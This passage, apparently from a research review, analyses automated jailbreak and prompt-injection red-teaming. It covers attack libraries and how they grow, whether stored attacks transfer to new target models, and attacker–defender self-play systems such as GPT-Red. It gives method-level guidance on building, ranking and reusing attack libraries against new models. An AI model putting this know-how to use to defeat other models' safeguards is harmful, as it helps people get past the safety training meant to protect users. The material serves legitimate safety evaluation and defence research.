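TAP's and JailbreakSkill's gains aren't directly comparable, because the methods use their calls differently and start from different success rates. A method that has already solved most of the goals has less room to improve. Of the goals still unsolved after ten calls on AdvBench, JailbreakSkill went on to solve 40%, more than any other method, and TAP was third with 33%. On HarmBench, JailbreakSkill solved 29%, behind ReNeLLM's 33%.

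GPT-5.4 accounts for much of the AdvBench gain. JailbreakSkill's ASR on this target rose 48.6 points, from 13.9% to 62.5%, while no other method gained more than 16.2 points. On the other four targets, JailbreakSkill gained an average of 9.8 points, less than TAP's 13.2.

The random-order experiment shows that the system could not have got most of this gain on GPT-5.4 by also trying the six starting entries it hadn't used. If at least one of the 16 starting entries can solve a goal, ten random draws have at least a 10/16 chance of solving it. Random order solved 10.2% of the AdvBench goals on GPT-5.4, so the starting entries can solve at most 10.2 / (10/16), or 16.3%. Trying all 16 would therefore have added at most 2.4 points to the ranked result of 13.9%.

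Rewriting the goals again with the old entries would have solved a few more, but it's hard to see how that could have raised the ASR above 60%. On this target, the new entries evidently solved many goals that the old ones could not. This is the clearest case in these experiments of library growth raising the success rate, and it happened where the old library's coverage was very low.

This didn't happen on HarmBench, where JailbreakSkill gained 14.2 points on GPT-5.4 and ReNeLLM gained 14.0 from the larger budget alone. One good new entry may solve many of AdvBench's repetitive goals at once, but HarmBench's goals are more varied.

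One could separate the effect of new entries from that of extra attempts by also giving the starting library 30 calls per goal, with several different rewrites from each entry. Any difference between the starting and evolved libraries' results would then be due to the new entries.

### Improvement without growth

A library can also improve while its size stays the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran MemoAttack on 400 AdvBench goals in sequence against Qwen3.5-397B. The library had a fixed capacity, so it could grow only until it was full.

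| Goals | Average attempts per goal |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 19.7 |
| 51–100 | 17.3 |
| 101–200 | 16.1 |
| 201–400 | 11.0 |

The average over the last 50 goals was 10.9 attempts per goal, 45% lower than over the first 50. Including the 1,145 attempts used to build the initial library, the average for the whole run was 17.0. In the separate test on 150 goals, the version without a library averaged 40.7 attempts per goal, counting each failure as 80 attempts, and the full system averaged 16.6. At that rate, the attempts saved match the number used to build the initial library after about 50 goals.

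Most of the decline in the average number of attempts probably came after the library was full. The 232-goal log from the previous section records 732 new entries and 602 deletions, which suggests that the library held roughly 130 entries by the end. The system added about three entries per goal, so at a steady rate it would have reached this size within about the first 50 goals. The average kept falling long after that.

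If the number of entries wasn't rising, something else must have made the system faster. Better entries may have replaced weak ones. The success records also grew longer, which gave the ranking more evidence. Or the later goals may have been more similar to goals the system had already solved. Freezing the entries after 50 goals while continuing to update their records would help separate the first explanation from the second. A less repetitive test set would address the third.

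It is also unclear which goals the run used. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe a pool of 300 goals for this phase, separate from the 100 they set aside for building the initial library, but the run covers 400. If the extra 100 were the ones set aside, the system had already worked on some of them, which could explain part of the decline.

The run used one target and one order of goals, and it measured attempts rather than the ASR. Still, it shows that a library can become more efficient without growing. This is consistent with the same team's earlier comparison, in which unmanaged growth did no better than no growth.

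### A larger library or a better one?

Adding entries to a library usually changes its quality as well as its size, and few experiments separate the two. *RedDarwin* describes a small test in which two coding agents attacked Gemini-3.8-Flash on 20 goals. Each agent worked both without a library and with the full library of 47 published attacks and 65 evolved ones. One agent, Kimi-Code, also worked with only the published attacks. The agents could adapt the entries or write their own attacks.

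| Agent | Entries available | Goals solved in 1 call | In 5 calls | In 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Code | None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi-Code | 47 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Kimi-Code | 112 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Grok-Build | None | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Grok-Build | 112 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

At ten calls, Kimi-Code's ASR rises from 25% to 50% to 75% as the library grows. Each goal is worth five percentage points, so the last increase is only five goals, from 10 to 15. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 19% of the time. A difference at least as large as the one between no library (five goals) and the full library (15 goals) would arise by chance much less often (p ≈ 0.004). Grok-Build's rise from six to ten goals is weak evidence by itself.

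Even if the last step is real, library size may have little to do with it, because the evolved attacks were much stronger on average than the published ones. As in the ten-goal example, adding better-than-average attacks improves results even when attacks are picked at random. Comparing the 47 published attacks with 47 evolved ones would hold size constant and show how much of the gain comes from quality alone.

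On the first call, both agents did slightly worse with some version of the library than without one. Kimi-Code solved two goals with the published attacks and four without a library, and Grok-Build solved one with the full library and two without. The reason may have been that a poorly chosen entry is worse than the agent's own first idea, but differences of one or two goals are too small to confirm this.

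With the same full library of 112 entries, Kimi-Code solved nine goals on its first call and Grok-Build solved one. Part of the difference comes from which attacks each agent chose, but an agent also has to carry out the chosen attack well.

A larger library can give the red team backups, in the form of several entries that solve the same goal. The ASR doesn't reflect this benefit because it counts each goal once, no matter how many entries solve it. In a larger test on 50 goals and three targets, RedDarwin's agent found an average of 2.6 different successful entries per goal within ten calls.

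### The shape of the curve

Coverage can't fall as a library grows, as long as the system keeps its old entries and they keep working. It usually rises more slowly as fewer unsolved goals remain. JailbreakSkill's results fit this pattern. Between ten entries and 16, coverage rose by an average of 1.7 points per entry, much less than for the first ten. It hadn't levelled off completely, and the results don't show where it would. The GPT-5.4 results show that coverage can also jump when a new entry works on goals that none of the others could solve.

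With good ranking, the curve for success within a fixed budget should stay close to the coverage curve. With random choice, once the library is larger than the budget, the curve would be flat if new entries are like the old ones and fall if they are worse. The AutoDAN-Turbo results suggest a slight rise between 21 and about 30 entries, but the gain was not linked to the number of entries added, so it is hard to attribute the rise to library size.

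The systems, whose libraries range from JailbreakSkill's 16 entries to MemoAttack's 130 or so, are hard to compare because they use different attackers, targets and budgets. They also define entries differently, so an entry can be a short description in one system and a complete program in another. Even within AutoDAN-Turbo, the libraries with 56 and 73 entries came from different attackers, and the smaller one had a slightly higher average ASR (57.7% against 56.4%).

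A direct test would draw random subsets of different sizes from one finished library and run them with the same attacker, goals, ranking method and ten-call budget. Zhang, Wang and colleagues kept MemoAttack's capacity fixed because repeated runs were too expensive. JailbreakSkill's starting library could be tested without any new calls to a target. The experiments already recorded how each of its 16 entries did on every goal, so a researcher could replay the ranked selection on subsets of four, eight or 12 entries.

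## Do stored attacks still work on a new target model?

Most of the results so far come from attacking the models that a system used to build its library. A red team also needs to know whether the library works on a model the team hasn't tested before. That model may be one from another developer that dates from the same period, or a later version that replaces a model the team already tests.

A developer can train a later version of a model to refuse the attacks that worked on the earlier one. Another developer's model may have different weaknesses, but its developer usually hasn't seen the attack library. An attack that works on two models from the same period may therefore still fail on the next version of either.

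The result also depends on what the red team reuses. It can resend an old prompt word for word, generate a new prompt from a library entry, or let an attacker model rework the entry after each refusal. A success with a reworked entry doesn't mean the old prompt still works.

### Sending identical prompts to several models

*JailbreakSkill* tests transfer between models of the same period. The researchers chose seven entries the system wrote during runs against GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, picking those that had solved the most previously unsolved goals. They froze the entries and tried them on new goals, against the original target and two models not used to develop them.

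Each entry produced one prompt per goal, and all three models received that same prompt. If the system had written new prompts for each model, a difference in the results could have come from better wording rather than from the target. Chance still affects the results, because a model may answer the same prompt differently if given it again.

| Entry | Original target | ASR on original target | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM 5.2 |
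|---|---|---|---|---|
| antipattern | GPT-5.4 | 46.5% | 77.2% | 58.4% |
| jsonschema | GPT-5.4 | 23.6% | 33.6% | 6.4% |
| implicit | GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| metaframeantagonist | GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 60.7% | 55.4% |
| transcript | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 55.6% | 32.3% |
| research | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| forensic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.3% | 30.4% | 23.9% |
| **Average** | | 36.2% | 40.6% | 25.6% |

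The higher average on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is weak evidence that the new entries transfer well, because DeepSeek is an easy target. JailbreakSkill's starting library had already solved 97.9% of AdvBench goals on it within ten calls. The drop on GLM 5.2 is more informative because GLM isn't unusually hard. The starting library did better on it than on any of the three original targets. The new entries' average success still fell by almost a third on GLM, which suggests that some of them exploit weaknesses specific to the model they came from.

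Individual entries varied widely around the averages. Two of the four entries from GPT-5.4 did better on both new models, while another's success rate fell from 44.4% to zero on GLM. On a separate set of 55 goals, that entry succeeded on 30.9% against GPT-5.4 and again never succeeded against GLM, so the failure isn't specific to one test set.

A low success rate can also hide partial success. On GLM, the "research" entry succeeded on only 3% of the goals, but the judge gave 57 of its 67 responses a score of 3 or 4 out of 5. In those responses, GLM gave specific information without fully achieving the goal. GLM mostly refused the "implicit" entry. In a library that records only success or failure, these two entries would look almost the same, although "research" is a much better candidate for revision.

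### Frozen entries on unseen models

*RedDarwin* also tests models of the same period, but it reuses whole attack procedures instead of identical prompts. In the StrongREJECT test described earlier, the researchers froze 11 of the best evolved entries and five of the best original attacks and ran them with fixed settings. Three of the seven targets were new to the system: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiniMax M3.

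The evolved entries averaged 64.6% on these three models, against 37.5% for the original attacks. But the advantage came entirely from two of them.

| Unseen target | Original attacks | Evolved entries |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.0% | 45.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.6% | 87.5% |

On Gemini, the development work produced no average gain over the selected published attacks. One evolved entry, CensureCite, succeeded on 96.5% of attempts in development but only 12% on Gemini. Another, RACE 2.0, rose from 78% to 84% and did better on Gemini than any other entry tested.

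These before-and-after figures reflect a change of goals as well as a change of target, because development used AdvBench goals and the later test used StrongREJECT. On the StrongREJECT goals, CensureCite averaged 87.5% against the four development targets, so changing the goals lowered its score by only nine points, while moving to Gemini lowered it by about 75. RACE 2.0 averaged 62.5% on those goals against the old targets, so its rise on Gemini was 21.5 points rather than six.

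### What an agent can do with ten calls

In a separate test, RedDarwin gave the library to Kimi-Code, the coding agent from the previous section, and allowed it up to ten calls per goal. The agent could again adapt the entries or write its own attacks. It achieved all 50 goals against GPT-5.6 Sol, 46 (92%) against Claude Sonnet 5 and 40 (80%) against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Against Sol and Claude, it succeeded more often on its first call than TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo or JailbreakSkill did after ten calls.

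This is good evidence that a library can be useful on a new model, but it isn't a test of unchanged attacks. The agent also kept its success records from one goal to the next, so what it had learned about the target helped with later goals.

With only 50 goals, the results are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are about 81% to 97% for Claude and about 67% to 89% for Gemini. GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't a fully new target, because the system had developed its attacks against GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model from the same generation. *RedDarwin* acknowledges that the two may share vulnerabilities.

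All these results depend on one judge, a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the human check of 100 responses, one annotator rejected five of the judge's successes and the other rejected three, or roughly 5% to 9% of the responses each annotator considered failures. If the judge had a 5% chance of counting any failed attempt as a success, ten failed attempts would produce at least one false success about 40% of the time. The real risk is probably lower, since clear refusals are hard to misjudge. The other methods also had ten calls and the same judge, so false successes alone are unlikely to explain RedDarwin's lead.

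### Do attacks decay from one version to the next?

*RedDarwin* provides some indirect evidence on how attacks age. It ran 47 attacks published between August 2023 and May 2026 on the same four recent models. The averages below group the original attacks by year.

| Year of publication | Attacks | Average ASR on the four models |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 9.8% |
| 2024 | 20 | 20.9% |
| 2025 | 7 | 10.4% |
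| 2026 | 10 | 29.5% |

The newest attacks did about three times as well as the oldest, but success didn't decline steadily with age. Attacks from 2024 did twice as well as those from 2025. Different kinds of attack were published in different years, so age isn't the only explanation. Results also varied by target. TAP, published in 2023, still succeeded on 96% of goals against DeepSeek-V4-Flash but on only 14% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

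A more direct approach is to run the same attacks on older and newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) evaluates 11 published methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models, using the same judge for all of them. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a model family, which supports the idea that published attacks decay. However, the researchers trained the judge on responses from Llama-2-7B and GPT-4o-mini, so it may be less accurate on models that write differently. Attacks also failed on some small models only because those models couldn't follow the complicated instructions.

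By contrast, *REPRO* (2026), which describes a system that evolves attack prompts, reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with little adaptation. This is an informal observation, because the researchers didn't measure how often the attacks worked.

A later version can also be easier to attack. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared Anthropic's Fable 5 with its successor, Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models agreed. With TAP, the success rate rose from 5.0% on Fable 5 to 8.8% on Fable 5.1. With a method that rewrites the request once to be more persuasive, it rose from 0.4% to 7.6% (from 33 successes to 597).

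Part of the difference with TAP arose because Fable 5 more often gave no answer. Among attempts that got an answer, TAP succeeded on 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Counting only answered attempts barely changed the gap for persuasion, which succeeded on 0.7% against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1. But TAP's success rate on requests concerning child safety fell by nearly half from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

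Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, so both the attacker and the target changed. He argues that the stronger attacker doesn't explain the much larger rise for persuasion, because it should help all methods about equally. But a method with only one attempt depends heavily on its first prompt, so a better attacker might help it more than it helps TAP. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle this.

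If the rise is even partly real, retiring the persuasion entries after 33 successes in 7,826 attempts would have left the library without one of the best ways to attack the next version. But the study used new prompts for each model, so it doesn't show whether a stored prompt that failed on Fable 5 would have worked on Fable 5.1.

In the same study, fixed templates, which make up much of an old library, succeeded on at most 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts against each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco didn't run them on Fable 5.1. The templates came from h4rm3l, which was very useful as a parent attack in RedDarwin. The original h4rm3l succeeded there on 88% of goals against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two studies used different settings, but they show that an attack can be nearly useless against one developer's models and still work well against another's.

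### The capability gap

Attacks may also become less effective because the target gets more capable in general. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, presented at ICLR 2026. They used four attack methods, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 HarmBench goals with up to 25 attempts each. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals wouldn't affect the results.

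They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, both between 0 and 1, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The gap is positive when the attacker is more capable and negative when the target is. For most targets, success followed an S-shaped curve. The median curve was

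logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

For example, if both models score 0.62, the gap is zero and the predicted ASR is about 31%. If the same attacker faces a target that scores 0.80, the predicted ASR falls to about 9%. Replacing the attacker with one that also scores 0.80 brings it back to 31%. A red team that never updates its attacker model should therefore expect its results to get worse as targets improve, even if no developer trains against its attacks.

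Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their capabilities would predict, but later Llama models lost this advantage. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the early models had unusually strict safety training. The later models' loss doesn't fit well with the steady improvement that *JailMeter* found within families, perhaps because the two studies used different attacks and different Llama models. Safety training can outweigh general capability, so the curve can't replace a test of the actual target.

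Small errors in the benchmark would also change the curve's predictions a lot for the most capable models. Raising the target's score from 0.90 to 0.92 cuts the predicted odds of success by about a third.

It isn't clear how far the curve applies to attackers that use a library, because the four methods in the study started each goal from scratch. A stored entry may let a weak attacker use what a stronger one discovered. In JailbreakSkill, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the seven entries above, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used them to write prompts that worked on GPT-5.4. This suggests that a library can make up for part of the capability gap. A direct test would run weak and strong attackers against the same new target, with and without the library.

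### Why old rankings are a poor reason to delete entries

A red team with limited room might keep the entries with the best records and delete the rest. RedDarwin's results show that this could have discarded useful attacks against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table lists the five evolved entries with the highest development scores, followed by three lower-ranked entries.

| Entry | Average ASR in development | ASR on Gemini 3.8 Flash |
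|---|---|---|
| RebusTranscription | 100% | 66% |
| WitnessCollate | 98.5% | 32% |
| CogHarmSearch | 97% | 24% |
| CensureCite | 96.5% | 12% |
| BackcastDecode | 96.5% | 26% |
| TAP 2.0 | 91.5% | 80% |
| RACE 2.0 | 78% | 84% |
| LASH (original attack) | 47% | 80% |

A library with only the top five entries would have averaged 32% per entry on Gemini. It would have left out the three entries that worked best on that model. One of those was LASH, an unrevised attack whose development score was less than half that of any of the top five. Together, the five might still have solved many of the goals, but probably with more calls.

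For the 11 evolved entries, the ranking in development had little relation to the ranking on the new models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.4 on MiniMax M3, 0.3 on GLM-5.3-Flash and −0.3 on Gemini. With so few entries, none of these is clearly different from zero. The researchers had also selected only entries with high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Old scores may still help to separate strong attacks from ineffective ones, but they poorly predict how the strong ones will rank.

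An entry's old average score mostly reflects how well it suits the models it was tested on. If those models share a weakness, several entries can score well by exploiting it, and all of them may fail on a model without it. An entry with a lower average may exploit a different weakness, which would make it a more valuable backup than another entry that resembles the top scorers. Deleting exact duplicates is much safer than deleting low scorers, because the library keeps the method.

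### A procedure for a new target

The procedure below is a synthesis of these results. None of the studies has tested it as a whole.

The red team should first freeze the library and record its version, along with the attacker model, judge, settings and query budget. If the library changes during the test, the team can't tell whether a result comes from the new target or the changed library. Fang and colleagues similarly run their rebuilt attacks with fixed settings so that others can repeat the tests.

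The judge has to stay the same too. On one set of labelled responses, *JailMeter* found that a judge using StrongREJECT's method recognised only 26% of the real successes, while another recognised 99% but also accepted many failures. If a team switched from the second judge to the first when a new model came out, many attacks that still worked would seem to have stopped working.

Next, the team should run a varied sample of entries instead of only the highest-ranked ones. The sample should cover different mechanisms and include some retired entries. Testing 20 entries on ten goals each would take 200 calls at one call per attempt. If one in ten entries works well on the new model, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one that does.

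For some entries, the team should send both an old prompt and a new one made from the same entry. If the old prompt fails and the new one works, the developer may have blocked the wording but not the method. If both fail repeatedly, the method may no longer work, or the attacker may be too weak to use it. Trying a stronger attacker would help show which explanation is right.

One attempt isn't enough to tell whether a stored attack still works, because the target's responses vary. Nguyen and colleagues sent unchanged harmful requests 100 times each to the models in their study. Even with a strict judge, half of the requests got a harmful answer at least once. Ten failures on different goals aren't conclusive either, since an attack with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten about 11% of the time.

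The team should record the results separately for the new target and give older records only a small weight, as discussed earlier for success records. The new records should distinguish refusals, partial answers and full successes, so that the team can see which entries to use first and which almost work and might succeed after a revision.

The team should wait until then to unfreeze the library and let the system learn from the failures. The system can revise entries that got partial answers, combine entries that solved different goals, and write new ones for goals no entry solved. It should test all of these on goals it didn't use for learning. It should also save each revision as a new entry, because a revision can stop working on some models, as RedDarwin's revised PAIR did on two of its four targets.

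Finally, the team should keep entries that failed on this target but work on others. It can leave them out of the normal search for the new model, so they don't crowd out better ones, and include a few in the sample when the next version arrives. It can archive even the entries that fail on every current target, since the persuasion results on Fable 5.1 suggest that a method can become useful again.

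## What changes when attacker and defender are trained against each other?

In the systems described so far, the target stays the same while the attacker searches for weaknesses. A developer can instead train both sides together, which researchers call self-play. The defender trains on the attacks that work, and the attacker then targets the improved defender.

The attacker in this arrangement usually stores its knowledge in its weights instead of a library, so it can suffer the catastrophic forgetting that a library avoids. The defender can forget too, because each round of training changes its weights.

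### How an old skill fades

Most trained attackers learn through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward. In self-play, the attacker earns a reward by beating the current defender. Once the defender resists role-play, role-play attacks earn nothing while other attacks still earn some reward, so the attacker uses role-play less and less. The reward doesn't depend on whether the attacker can still write good role-play attacks.

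Suppose there are only three attacks: role-play, encoding and false authority. Each time the defender trains on a new attack, it learns to block that attack but forgets its oldest defence, so it always blocks two of the three.

| Round | The defender blocks | The attacker learns | After retraining, the defender forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role-play, encoding | False authority | Role-play |
| 2 | Encoding, false authority | Role-play | Encoding |
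| 3 | False authority, role-play | Encoding | False authority |
| 4 | Role-play, encoding | False authority | Role-play |

By round 4, the defender is back where it started. The attacker has found a way past every new defender, and every defender has learned to stop the latest attack, so the training looks successful for both, even though neither is any better than in round 1.

The example assumes that the attacker finds each gap immediately, but an attacker that has almost stopped using the old attack may not. If it tries role-play once in 10,000 attempts and a round has 1,000 attempts, it has only about a 10% chance of trying role-play in that round. The defence against role-play could lapse for many rounds before training revealed the gap, while an outsider who still used role-play would get through at once.

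Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, raised the same concern about systems that detect malicious network traffic. They warned that attackers might exploit a detector's forgetting. A developer could store every past sample and keep retraining on all of them, but they doubted this would be feasible with large volumes of traffic.

### Old attacks and old opponents

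Replay, a standard remedy for forgetting, works well for the defender. If the developer keeps old attacks and mixes them into every round of training, the defender in the example trains on all three attacks and can learn to block them all, which stops the cycle.

The equivalent for the attacker is a pool of past defenders. In the table, false authority beats only the first defender, role-play only the second and encoding only the third. An attacker that knows only one attack therefore wins a third of the time, however well it carries out that attack, and so does an attacker that knows all three but chooses blindly. To win every time, an attacker has to keep all three attacks and work out which defender it is facing.

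Training against a pool of defenders therefore rewards the attacker for probing its target as well as for remembering old attacks. But it preserves only the skills that beat at least one defender in the pool, and each added defender leaves less training time for the newest one.

### How GPT-Red learns

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes the largest published example of this approach, an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection and has had less training on jailbreaks.

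Each round of self-play begins with an ordinary task for the defender, such as searching the web or editing code. The system chooses a defender, a harmful objective and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a search result or a downloaded file. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the attack. The attacker can repeat this many times, but only the final version counts.

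Automatic checks give the attacker no reward if it breaks the rules, for example by editing something a real attacker couldn't reach. If the attack is valid, the defender resumes its task with the planted text in place. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful objective. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the task, so it can't earn a reward by refusing to work. The system then updates both models.

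GPT-Red started with the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of OpenAI's past models, up to and including GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues also mixed in ordinary training tasks, a form of replay, so that the attacker would keep its general abilities.

They don't describe any separate reward for diversity. The variety in attacks comes from the pool of defenders. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In another experiment, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. These attacks didn't always work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

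Rewarding diversity directly seems riskier. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to attack fixed targets. Its average success rate on the training goals rose from 34% to 85%, but its successful attacks were slightly less diverse than the untrained model's. Adding a reward for diversity sometimes improved both diversity and success on new goals, but in other runs training collapsed and produced a very poor attacker. Nobody has compared a diversity reward with a pool of defenders in the same experiment.

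### Results against people and frozen models

Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people wrote indirect prompt injections. A frozen GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could test its attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still.

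The comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with access to the target is the best evidence that the training helped, because both could test and revise their attacks. GPT-Red tended to run more tests, but it also succeeded more often with the same number of tests. The comparison with people is less direct, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

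They also gave both models ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. The models could choose the order of the tasks and carry lessons from one attempt to the next. Both models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. A trained attacker can evidently use notes kept outside its weights, so a developer can both train an attacker and give it a library.

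### Does the attacker forget?

Wallace and colleagues tested forgetting in one controlled experiment, but not in GPT-Red's own training run. The experiment used direct prompt injections, which are messages written to override higher-priority instructions. The researchers saved copies of the attacker and the defender at several stages of self-play, then tested each saved attacker against each saved defender.

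Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, including the early ones. In the three-attack example, each new attacker would fail against most of the earlier defenders, so this result is good evidence that the attacker in the experiment wasn't cycling through the same attacks.

A late attacker that beats early defenders has not necessarily kept its old skills, because early defenders are easier to beat and a new technique may work on them. A better test would be to instruct the late attacker to use an early kind of attack and measure how well it does. This should be feasible with GPT-Red, because Wallace and colleagues found that it follows guidance about which strategy to use.

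They also trained an attacker against a defender that didn't change. The attacker improved mainly against that defender, did worse against others and was more likely to settle on a few strategies. They mention this result only briefly and without figures, but it agrees with the idea that an attacker learns narrow skills from a fixed opponent.

A separate test replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training run, unchanged, on several GPT models. The attacks succeeded much more often on earlier GPT-5 models than on later ones, up to nearly twice as often. This shows that the later models resist these attacks better, and that a collection of old attacks still works on old models. The test doesn't show whether GPT-Red forgets old attacks, because it reused saved attacks and GPT-Red didn't have to produce them again.

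### An attacker that starts from research papers

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined a trained attacker with stored records of its attempts. They first used GPT-4o to extract strategies from ten papers on jailbreaks and any code published with them. The attacker, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, turned these strategies into prompts for 4,000 goals. The first defender was RR, a small Llama model that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks.

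The system stores successful and failed attempts separately. For each unsolved goal, the attacker reads its failures, analyzes why they failed and proposes a revised or new strategy. The system adds new failures to the record for the next pass. The researchers also train the attacker on its successes, once midway through the round and once at the end. A round ends when the attacker has solved 95% of the goals or completed five passes.

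They then train the defender to refuse the successful prompts. To limit forgetting, they restart from the original defender each round and train it on all the attacks collected so far. The training data also includes 20,000 harmless conversations. The attacker, however, keeps its training from one round to the next.

The table shows results on 100 goals not used for training. An attack counts as successful if at least one of eight prompts works.

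| Stage | Attacker's success rate against the current defender |
|---|---|
| Round 1, before training the attacker | 55% |
| Round 1, after training the attacker | 73% |
| Round 1, after retraining the defender | 4% |
| Round 2, after training the attacker | 9% |
| Round 2, after retraining the defender | 7% |

Nearly all of the defender's improvement came in the first round. The second-round drop from 9% to 7% is a difference of only two goals, so it isn't evidence that the second retraining helped against this attacker.

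The low success rates could also mean that the attacker had stopped finding new kinds of attack. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that, under favourable conditions, retraining a traffic detector once could stop most further attacks by the same method. They didn't expect this to last once attackers could change their traffic more freely. Similarly, a stronger attacker might have got past the defender that reduced this one's success rate to 4%.

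Wang and colleagues tested each version of the attacker against LAT, another hardened Llama model, which they didn't retrain. The success rate rose from 39% to 57% after the first round and 60% after the second, so learning to attack the retrained defender didn't make the attacker worse against LAT. As with GPT-Red, these results don't show whether the attacker kept its old methods or found new ones.

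The kinds of attack that worked did change between the first round and the second. Fictional scenarios and role-play fell from about a quarter of the successes to less than 5%, while neutral technical language and indirect questions became the most common. This looks like the beginning of the cycle in the three-attack example. Two rounds are too few to show whether role-play would have returned later, and Wang and colleagues warn that further rounds might cause catastrophic forgetting.

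### Testing the defender on other attacks

Wang and colleagues also tested the defenders on six kinds of attack that had appeared in some form in their training. The original defender blocked at least 96% of the prompts in five of them, but the sixth, which hides the request in computer code, succeeded 68.5% of the time. After two rounds, no attack of any of the six kinds succeeded. The defender showed no sign of forgetting, as expected when each retraining includes the old attacks.

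The results on five published attacks that weren't among the ten papers are harder to interpret. Three had never worked on the original defender, so they couldn't show any improvement in the defender. The success rate of a fourth fell from 3.75% to 1.25%.

The fifth, called Simple Adaptive Attack, fell from 100% to 96% after the first round and to 38% after the second. The original 100% came from a rule-based judge, while a language model judged most of the same defender's responses to be safe. The later drop may therefore partly reflect a change in how the defender worded its responses, so it isn't clear evidence that the second round did more good than the attacker's own results indicate.

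### An archive that trains the defender

*Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) introduced CEMMA, which trains the defender on stored attacks. It targets models that accept images as well as text. Each attack consists of an image and a written request, and the system changes only the text.

CEMMA creates new prompts by rewording an existing one, transferring the structure of a successful prompt to a failed one, or comparing a success with a failure and applying the difference to a third prompt. AutoDAN-Turbo also compares two attempts, but it uses the difference to write a library entry rather than another prompt.

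The system adds each successful prompt to an archive, rewrites the defender's harmful response as a refusal, and trains the defender to give that refusal instead. It mixes these examples with a much larger number of harmless conversations. The attacker then works against the updated defender, and its new successes join the old ones in the archive, so each new round of training includes replay of earlier attacks.

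Shi and colleagues compared CEMMA with training on a fixed set of attacks. On VLGuard, a set of harmful requests not used in training, attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 17.9% of the time before either kind of training, 13.2% after training on the fixed set and 5.1% after training with CEMMA. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older and weaker model, the figures were 66.7%, 39.5% and 34.2%.

These tests were probably very small, because Qwen's 13.2% and 5.1% match 5 out of 38 requests and 2 out of 39, and LLaVA's percentages match 15 and 13 out of 38. Both forms of training clearly helped LLaVA, but the advantage of an evolving archive over a fixed one could easily be due to chance.

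The experiment was small in other ways too. It used 20 prompts per round for three rounds, so the archive could hold at most 60 attacks under the published algorithm. Shi and colleagues also didn't test each new defender on the attacks from every earlier round. The archive should reduce forgetting, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

### Are new attacks made from old parts?

An attack library is more useful to defenders if future attacks reuse parts of old ones. *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, presented at ICLR 2026, examines the hypothesis that new jailbreaks are mostly new combinations of skills found in earlier attacks.

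CEMMA provides some evidence that combining different kinds of attack makes them more effective. When Shi and colleagues let each family of attacks evolve separately, the strong families stayed strong and the weak ones improved only a little. The weak families improved much more when they could include structures from the others. When GPT-5 wrote the prompts using all three methods of creating them, the success rate against a fixed target rose from 38.6% to a peak of 78.6%. RedDarwin's results from combining published attacks are consistent with this.

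These results show that recombining old parts can produce strong attacks, but CEMMA and RedDarwin were designed to recombine what they already had, so the results aren't evidence that most new attacks come about this way.

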